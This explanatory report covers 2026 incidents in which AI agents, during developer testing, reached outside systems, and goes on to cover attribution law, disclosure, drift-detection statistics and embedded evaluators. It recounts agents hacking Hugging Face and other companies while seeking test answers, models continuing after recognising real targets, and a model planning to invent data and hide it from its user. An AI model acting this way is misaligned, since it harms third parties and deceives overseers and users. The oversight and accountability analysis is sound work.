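**"It was not us"** is a dispute about attribution, or who is responsible for an act. Some of the agents on the wiki used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have typed that. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, where anyone can rent a machine. A series of visits from OpenAI's own network, starting on 21 June, was more telling, and the visitor browsed the way a person would. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the link through its own investigation, and the victim might never have made it alone.

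A developer can also admit that the model was its own but blame a contractor for the error. Meta attributed its incident to a mistake by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Contracts and configuration records can show who set up a test, but the developer still chose the contractor and could have checked its work.

The excuse "we did not mean it" is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe intent directly. Investigators have to infer it from what the party stood to gain, what warnings it received and what it did once it knew of the breach.

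The strength of the defense "It was not against the rule" depends on the rule's wording and on how the party interpreted it before the incident. A company that adopts a narrow interpretation only after an incident is less believable than one that published the same interpretation a year before the incident.

### The incidents of 2026

| Developer and target | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Who found it |
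| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from late May | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face, which could not tell whose agents they were |
| OpenAI: the German wiki | 24 May–22 June | Apparently by 21 June | 4 September | A wiki moderator, then outside researchers |
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
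| Meta: one company | Before August | After Irregular told it | 5 August | Irregular |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | By 19 September | Irregular |

Most of the discoveries followed from OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, which led Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests two days later. Irregular, which had built the tests in which the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents occurred, says it had informed all the relevant developers by the end of the month. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the others might have taken much longer to learn what their models had done.

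### Were the developers careful?

OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents were looking for answers to a test OpenAI was running, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the intrusion did not raise their scores. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. A company that wanted to attack a competitor or supplier would be very unlikely to do it this way.

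Several states of mind lie between intent and innocent error. American criminal law commonly distinguishes between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly (ignoring a serious risk one is aware of) and negligently (missing a risk one should have noticed). A warning can turn negligence into recklessness if the person who receives it understands it and carries on anyway.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the security team repaired an affected service, and testing resumed. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem did not realize what the earlier activity meant, but it accepts that some of the signals should have triggered an earlier response.

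OpenAI also had monitors that check what agents write as they reason through a task, but it did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that it had unintentionally rewarded agents for similar cheating during training. This makes it harder to treat the agents as an outside force, because OpenAI had helped shape their behavior.

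On this account the company was careless, because its staff had the relevant facts but did not put them together. The account is mostly OpenAI's own, although the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the agents' behavior. They could read the agents' written reasoning, which investigators can rarely do with human suspects. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". This is evidence about how the agent chose its actions, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew of the attack or approved it.

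Anthropic's error was simpler. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told its models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company had checked the connections carefully enough or watched the tests in real time, so the earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems mostly fair, but one model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that it had reached a real company's systems and continued anyway.

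AI developers now know this can happen, so ignorance will be a weaker excuse next time. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. A California lawsuit, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours. No court has tested that claim.

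### Were they candid?

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack only one day after making the connection, but the victim had already reported the attack publicly and to law enforcement, and someone else might have identified the agents. The wiki is a better test of candor because nobody outside was pressing for an explanation. Someone on OpenAI's network was reading the site by 21 June, but the company did not publicly acknowledge the episode until 5 September, the day after the researchers published their report.

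OpenAI said that it had treated misaligned behavior as a research matter, to describe in system cards and papers, and that the industry had no standard for reporting it. This is partly reasonable, since a developer sees a great deal of odd behavior in training and can't announce all of it. But the thousands of posts were on someone else's website, and its owner could reasonably expect to hear about them. According to Reuters, OpenAI published a disclosure framework on 16 September and promised to lean toward openness "even when significance is uncertain".

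Anthropic told organizations that had suspected nothing, and published three days later. It then widened its search, and *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this found a fourth case, again in a test built by the same partner. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less serious incidents, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check its view that the incidents did little harm.

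Meta confirmed its incident the day the technology publication *The Information* reported it. The company said it was still investigating and promised a full retrospective, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

Google made sure the three affected companies knew, but said nothing in public for about seven weeks, until the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the incidents did not require disclosure because its models had done no damage. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* adds as another reason that Google thought its safety measures had worked. By its account, the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

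Google is probably right about the law. SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents covers a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Google's position is weaker under the White House commitments of 2023, whose signatories promised to work toward sharing information about safety risks with one another and with governments. But "work toward" is weak, and the promise does not mention the public. Google's silence is therefore a good example of the fourth denial succeeding, because the company kept within the rules while the public remained unaware that another major developer had the same problem.

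### What do repeated accidents show?

One accident says little about a developer, but several might say more. Suppose that careful developers have 0.5 serious incidents a year on average and careless ones have 2. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate *r*, the chance of exactly three in a year is

*r*³ × e^(−*r*) / 6.

This puts the probability at about 1.3% for a careful developer and 18% for a careless one, so a careless developer is about 14 times as likely to have three incidents. An observer who began with a 10% suspicion of carelessness had odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 14.3 gives about 1.6 to 1, or a 61% probability that the developer is careless.

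The calculation compares two kinds of developer that both have accidents, so it can't provide evidence of intent. To include intent, suppose the original 10% was 9% for a careless developer and 1% for one that allows incidents on purpose, and that both kinds have 2 incidents a year. After three incidents, these probabilities rise to 55% and 6%. Carelessness is still nine times as likely as intent, because both kinds of developer have incidents at the same rate. Only other evidence, such as an order, a motive or an ignored warning, could distinguish them.

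The result also depends heavily on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's first three cases all occurred in tests built by one partner and shared a mistake about internet access, so they were hardly independent. Counting them as a single lapse lowers the suspicion slightly, from 10% to 9%, because a careless developer would be expected to have more than one. If each company entered is counted instead, the suspicion rises to 61%. A yearly count also ignores how much a developer tests. Anthropic found its first three cases in six of 141,006 runs, and a company that ran a tenth as many tests would have had fewer chances to go wrong.

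Outsiders also see only the incidents that someone reports. A careless developer that had two incidents a year and disclosed one in four would show 0.5 a year, the same as a careful developer that disclosed everything. If two developers are equally careless, the one that searches harder for incidents or reports them more openly looks worse. Google's public count would have stayed at zero without the newspaper report. In the same lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control when it had told investigators of more than 80.

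An observer can partly correct for this by asking who found each incident. Any such incident is evidence of a lapse, but if the developer found and disclosed it, that is also evidence that its search for such incidents works. If outsiders found it months later, that is evidence that the developer either monitored poorly or kept quiet.

### How the law avoids proving intent

Courts have long dealt with motives that nobody can prove, often by making motive irrelevant. In *negligence* cases, a court asks whether a party failed to take the care a reasonable party would have taken, and whether that failure caused the harm. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a simple version of the test, in which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. For example, if $1 million of monitoring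 would remove a 5% chance of a $50 million loss, a developer that skips it is negligent, because the monitoring would prevent an average loss of $2.5 million.

OpenAI's unused monitors would matter under this test, since extending a tool a company already has is usually cheaper than building one. OpenAI could reply that nobody foresaw what the agents would do, but that defense would be weaker for September than for April.

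Under *strict liability*, a party pays for harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued that they should also apply it to training and deploying advanced AI. A victim could then win without access to the developer's internal warnings. But a careful developer would pay as much for a given harm as a careless one, and a developer that told an unsuspecting victim about an intrusion would give that victim grounds to sue.

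Other laws still refer to intent, which makes them hard to apply to AI agents. In late September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026) reports that lawyers consulted by CNBC called it the first public case of its kind. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* explains that LASST relies partly on a California law against intentionally accessing computers without permission. A court may have to decide whose intention counts when an agent chose the target.

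LASST alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards and supervised its agents poorly. OpenAI agrees that the models ran with reduced safeguards. Developers do this to measure what a model can do, and Anthropic did it too. So OpenAI meant to run a risky test, but that doesn't show it meant the test to reach anyone else's computers. OpenAI told ABC News that the suit is "completely without merit" (*OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). LASST was not hacked, and bases its claim of harm on the staff time it spent explaining the incident to regulators and the public.

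### When does a state answer for private conduct?

Under international law, too, a state can be responsible for a breach it did not intend. The usual reference is the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat much of the text as existing law. Under them, a state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Intent matters only where the obligation itself requires it, as the ban on genocide does.

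International law attributes the conduct of an army or intelligence service to its state, even if officials exceed their orders. It generally attributes private conduct to a state only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed and trained the contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because it had not been shown to have effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall control" of an organized armed group, but the International Court declined to follow it in 2007.

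If a private company's agent accidentally entered a foreign ministry's network, the act would not normally be attributable to the company's government. The government might still have failed in *due diligence*, its duty to take reasonable steps against harm that it knows is coming from its territory. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. A government that learned of an escaped agent and did not use a channel such as the one between the United States and China to give warning would face a similar argument.

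States disagree about whether they have a duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Britain and Israel, for example, have questioned whether there is enough state practice to establish a specific rule. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes putting the duty into practice through companies that rent out computing power. States could require these companies to identify customers, keep records and suspend dangerous work, with stricter requirements where the harm is more serious and the provider has more control. The proposal targets AI operations that together constrain another state, even though none clearly crosses a legal threshold on its own.

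### Could a state blame its own agent?

Suppose an intelligence service gives an AI agent a broad task, such as mapping foreign power companies, and the agent shuts one down. The state's claim that nobody ordered the shutdown is a weak legal defense, because the service chose to deploy the agent and the service's conduct is the state's conduct. The rule about officials who exceed their orders also supports holding the state responsible, although its drafters had people in mind. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed the principle that accountability for weapons "cannot be transferred to machines".

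Legal scholars have mostly worried about individuals escaping punishment. Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2016) that an autonomous weapon could commit a serious violation without any person acting intentionally or recklessly, so criminal courts might have nobody to convict. She proposes making the state pay for the harm. Bérénice Boutin's 2023 work on military AI also focuses on state responsibility, including for how states develop and acquire these systems.

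A state might instead plead *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it impossible to meet an obligation. The 2001 articles rule out this defence if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government that released an agent after the incidents of 2026 would struggle to argue that the agent's escape was unforeseen.

The state would do better to lie about the facts, by saying that the agent belonged to a private company or that it had escaped and nobody controlled it. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that a rogue AI could become a new kind of attacker, while defense planning assumes that attackers are people. They also list the loss of confident attribution among the ways that deterrence could fail. Before July 2026, a government that blamed a runaway agent would have sounded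 absurd, but now it could point to a real case in which the victim could not tell who was responsible.

A state that blames an AI agent could make its claim more believable by stopping the agent, warning the victim and handing over the logs. A state that had planned the operation would be reluctant to do any of this. An honest state might also be reluctant, because the logs would reveal what its agents can do and which networks it was watching.

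## How can outsiders detect a developer's slow drift from its commitments?

Suppose a developer gives outside testers an average of six weeks with each new model, and the time varies by about a week between models. If the average slips to five and a half weeks, no single testing period looks unusual. An observer who judges each release alone can't distinguish this decline from ordinary variation. To detect it, someone has to record the testing time for every release and add up the shortfalls from six weeks.

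### Adding up small deviations

Factories have the same problem with machines that slip slightly out of adjustment. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative-sum test*, which keeps a running total of deviations and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that accumulating evidence in this way can detect a small but persistent shift much faster. (Nuclear inspectors use similar sums to look for small, repeated losses of material.)

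The formula is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*).

Here *x*ₜ is how far the reading in period *t* falls short of the baseline, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the usual size of the random variation, one week in the example. Each period, the observer subtracts a small *allowance*, *k*, so that ordinary random shortfalls don't build up. The total, *S*, starts at zero and never goes below it, and the alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*.

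Suppose the allowance is 0.25 and four readings fall short by 0.9, −0.3, 1.1 and 0.6, where the negative number means the second test was longer than usual. The total is 0.65 after the first reading, then 0.10, 0.95 and 1.30. The total is growing even though none of these tests is remarkable.

A simpler alarm goes off when a single reading is three standard deviations worse than the baseline, which here means a test shorter than three weeks. Chance alone produces such a reading 0.135% of the time, so a false alarm occurs about once every 740 periods. (SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives 370 because it counts alarms in both directions.) Once the average has slipped by half a standard deviation, a reading only has to be 2.5 standard deviations worse than the new average to set off the alarm, which happens 0.62% of the time, or about once every 161 periods.

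A cumulative-sum test with an allowance of 0.25 and a limit of 8 has about the same false-alarm rate. While nothing is wrong, the allowance keeps pulling the total back toward zero. After the slip, the total rises by 0.25 a period on average and takes about 29 periods to reach 8. This is less than the 32 periods you get by dividing 8 by 0.25, because the total can't fall below zero.

| | Single-reading alarm | Cumulative-sum test |
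| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time between false alarms | About 740 periods | About 740 periods |
| Average time to catch the drift | About 161 periods | About 29 periods |
| With quarterly reports | 40 years | 7 years |
| With weekly data | 3 years | 7 months |

With the better test, outsiders detect the drift five to six times as fast, and with weekly data they detect it 13 times as fast as with quarterly reports. How often a developer reports therefore matters at least as much as which test outsiders use.

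This comparison assumes that a quarterly figure is as noisy as a weekly one. If the quarterly figure were an average of 13 weekly measurements, it would be much steadier, and a suitably adjusted test would catch the drift in about a year. An observer who has only noisy quarterly figures can lower the limit. At a limit of 4, the test catches the drift in about three years but gives a false alarm about every 19 years.

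Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. Someone who followed ten developers on ten weekly measures each would get about seven false alarms a year. An alarm is a good reason to ask the developer a question, but it doesn't prove a breach.

The figures also assume that random errors are independent from one period to the next and that the evaluation stays the same. If the same overworked team runs every test, one bad reading makes another more likely, and false alarms become more common. A developer that switches to an easier evaluation will get better readings without improving its safeguards.

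Observers should set a baseline when a developer makes a commitment and compare its later conduct with that baseline. If they compare each year's conduct only with the previous year's, they accept every small decline as the new normal, which is how salami tactics succeed.

### Comparing a developer's documents

The easiest evidence to collect is already public. An observer can save each version of a developer's safety framework and check whether each change adds, removes or softens a duty, for example by replacing "will" with "may". METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the frameworks that companies have published since the Seoul summit. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, records policy changes and alleged violations on a dashboard called Watchtower. In Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group reports a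 consistent pattern of failures when a commitment conflicts with releasing a model. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) describes the group's earlier study of what 16 companies did about their Seoul promises. The Midas Project campaigns against the companies it tracks, but anyone can check its comparisons against the published texts.

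Comparing versions of a framework works well for detecting a dropped promise, such as Anthropic's pledge to define ASL-4 early. It fails when a company leaves the text alone but interprets it more narrowly or stops following it. The number of edits is a poor measure of drift, since a developer that never updates its framework may have stopped using it. The method is also harsher on companies that make precise promises, because it can only detect changes to promises a company has made.

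An observer can check whether a developer follows its framework by listing the assessments the framework promises and looking for each one in the system card. The Midas Project found the missing risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra in much this way. But a system card may describe tests on a slightly different model from the one on sale. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice'* reports that OpenAI ran some evaluations of o1 on near-final versions. The company's head of safety systems said the later changes were too minor to need new tests, but accepted that OpenAI should have explained the difference more clearly.

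Developers also publish system cards only when they release a model, so the cards provide few data points. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a web page for safety results and promised to share figures "on an ongoing basis". Such a page could help outsiders track changes over time if the company kept the same tests and left the old results up.

A checklist shows whether an assessment exists, but judging its quality takes an expert. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems that automate research. The section would have passed a checklist, but METR decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, how its questions were framed, and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to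 such surveys.

In November METR published a review of the same section in Anthropic's August report. When one reviewer examines successive reports, the standard for judging them stays fairly stable. But with two reports a year, even a good reviewer would need a long time to tell a slow decline from ordinary variation.

### Incident reports

Besides the incident reports that SB 53 requires, large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests. The state will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents, in annual reports that start in 2027, so outsiders won't be able to use them to track a single company.

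New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will add another set of reports. The legal publication Lawfare notes that the act has the same revenue threshold as SB 53, so smaller developers escape much of this scrutiny.

Developers can also publish incidents voluntarily. On 16 September OpenAI released six reports of misbehavior during training or evaluation. In one, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said the reports did not show how often its models did such things, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

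Outsiders can't use the reports to detect drift without a frequency, because a longer list next year might only reflect more testing or greater openness. A developer could fix most of this problem by reporting how many runs it searched and how it searched them, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its cybersecurity tests.

### Employees who report

Employees can see things that no published document contains, such as managers canceling a test or ignoring a warning. They may also know why the managers did it, which makes them the best source on intent. Outsiders otherwise have to guess at intent.

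SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. They can report to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

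For small breaches, the protection for reporting a violation is more useful than the one for reporting a substantial danger. One shortened test is hardly a substantial danger, but it may violate the developer's own framework, which is now illegal for a large developer. A vague framework weakens this protection too, because an employee can't easily tell whether testing is still "appropriate".

SB 53 doesn't list journalists among the people employees can safely report to, and contracts may discourage employees from speaking publicly. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and said it had never taken back anyone's equity.

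Whistleblowers are also better at exposing a single bad decision than a slow decline. Staff who have watched safeguards shrink for two years may have got used to it, as NASA's engineers did with the damaged seals. New hires from other companies may notice more, but they know less about what the safeguards used to be.

### What can an outside auditor see?

An external auditor checks a company's controls against agreed criteria and can demand records that the public never sees. The White House Accord's signatories have until the end of December to hire one. A yearly audit that covers only the day of the visit can miss changes during the rest of the year. The auditor can trace those changes by asking for the past year's weekly records, and it would take a company little effort to allow this in the contract.

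Much outside testing has been narrower still, because evaluators often received only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before its release.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.
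- Models may recognize a test and behave differently during it.

Apollo, which tests models for deception, points out that testing a finished model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the embedded work, but it is right about the timing.

### What did Anthropic and OpenAI promise?

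An *embedded evaluator* is an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow AI development and made such evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six-person team has office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its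 staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, have more limited arrangements.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organizations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI could detect it.
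- **METR** is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within the access agreed.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI to monitor training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes.

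This is less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

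In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The Accord's standard is much lower, so a program can satisfy it without meeting the pledge.

The disagreement became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not providing the promised access and had narrowed the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access while talks were still going on. Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more.

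Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Apollo Research has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke a promise or the two sides were just negotiating hard. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo may have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

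Even with full access, the pilots are too short to detect a slow decline without older records or a second visit. Weekly readings would produce 6 data points during Transluce's pilot and about 17 during Apollo's, but the cumulative-sum test needs about 29 on average to catch the drift in the example. Both groups might still find an existing weakness. In three weeks of work on OpenAI's monitoring system, published in October, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

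### Who pays, selects and can silence the evaluator?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Anthropic compares its program to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

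Money is less of a problem for the nonprofits than for the commercial firms. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no compensation for its work with developers, although they provide access and let it use their models for free. METR could not do this work without that access.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture may meet that standard because it is large enough to survive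 without Anthropic's fees, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

The rules on publication differ more than the rules on pay.

| Evaluator | What the developer can keep out of print |
| --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Passages in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly to a redaction |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Potentially everything, because SecureBio needs approval to publish |
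| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The restriction on internal models is serious, since Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise there. Transluce will give its complete findings to people with authority, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public.

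Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless it confirms the information independently or gets a formal statement from OpenAI. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An employee worried about a shortcut would therefore be unwise to confide in the evaluators. METR had asked developers in October to allow private staff interviews, which would avoid this problem.

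Apollo and Transluce kept the right to describe the limits they worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and Transluce will report which access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If evaluators published this information after every assessment, outsiders could use the refusals themselves as a measure of drift.

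### Keeping a log

Someone has to collect the evidence in one log, or each shortfall will look like the first. For every commitment, the log should name the measure and the baseline before the results come in, so that critics can't pick whichever measure makes the company look worst. It should also record the developer's explanation on the day it is given. A change from "this is only a pilot" one year to "nobody expected full access" the next is evidence of drift.

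Here is a specimen entry for Altman's pledge:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Promise | Independent evaluators at OpenAI will have employee-like access (Sam Altman, 12 September 2026) |
| Measure | How many of the outside assessors can both talk freely to staff and read internal messages |
| Baseline | All four, on the assumption that an ordinary employee can do both |
| Date checked | 5 December 2026 |
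| Deviation | Four short: none can read internal messages, according to Von Arx, and Transluce says its access is not employee-level |
| Developer's explanation | This is a first phase, no standards exist yet, and assessors can ask for more access |

OpenAI could object to the measure because Altman never said that "employee-like" included internal messages. If it does, the log should include the objection. The entry shows a gap between the pledge and the pilot three months later. A single measurement can't show whether the gap is growing or closing, so the next useful time to measure it is early 2027, when Transluce expects broader and deeper access.

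## What can states verify about each other's AI development?

Companies invite embedded evaluators in, but a government that wants to know what a rival state is training has no such invitation. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and, according to the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions, but they have announced no way to check on each other. After their September summit, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

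*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. Neither has to slow down, but each gets a warning of what the other is about to build.

Daley assumes both sides want this. They might if each expects the other to keep pace and fears an unpleasant surprise more than it values secrecy. A state that expected a short lead to become permanent would have no reason to warn anyone.

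National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters (groups of linked chips) to keep records in a form that reveals any tampering. A joint technical secretariat would receive limited reports from them, compare these with other evidence, and ask for access to a site when it found a discrepancy.

### What would the secretariat look at?

Verifying a state's AI development would first require a list of its chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) therefore expect that inspectors could track new chips from the factory to the data center.

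Chips already in use are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to find out where chips are, which an owner's name does not reveal. Inspectors can visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. States can also estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers in known places. The second method needs no visits, but it relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

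The secretariat could also use satellite images and electricity records to search for undeclared sites. How well this works depends on the size of the site.

| Nvidia H100 chips | Power | What is visible from outside | Time for a run of 10^25 FLOP | Time for a run of 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of that size | 29 days | 3 days |
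| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 10 months | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing: the site fits in a 12-meter container | 8 years | 10 months |

The descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The times hold if each chip achieves 40% of its rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

One program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site near that detection limit could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

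Inspectors have to find out what the chips are being used for, as well as where they are. Each operator would keep a log of its jobs, and the secretariat would have to check the log without reading the operator's secrets. One method uses a *hash*, a short string computed from data that in practice nobody can reproduce from different data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic in and out of a data center. If a question arises later, the operator has to produce a declared job that matches the hashes. The method does not cover computers that the state never declared.

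An inspector could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a neutral data center that both states build and guard. The operator would submit its real data there, and hashes made earlier would prove it was genuine. A program would then check whether the job had followed the rules, without showing the data to the other state.

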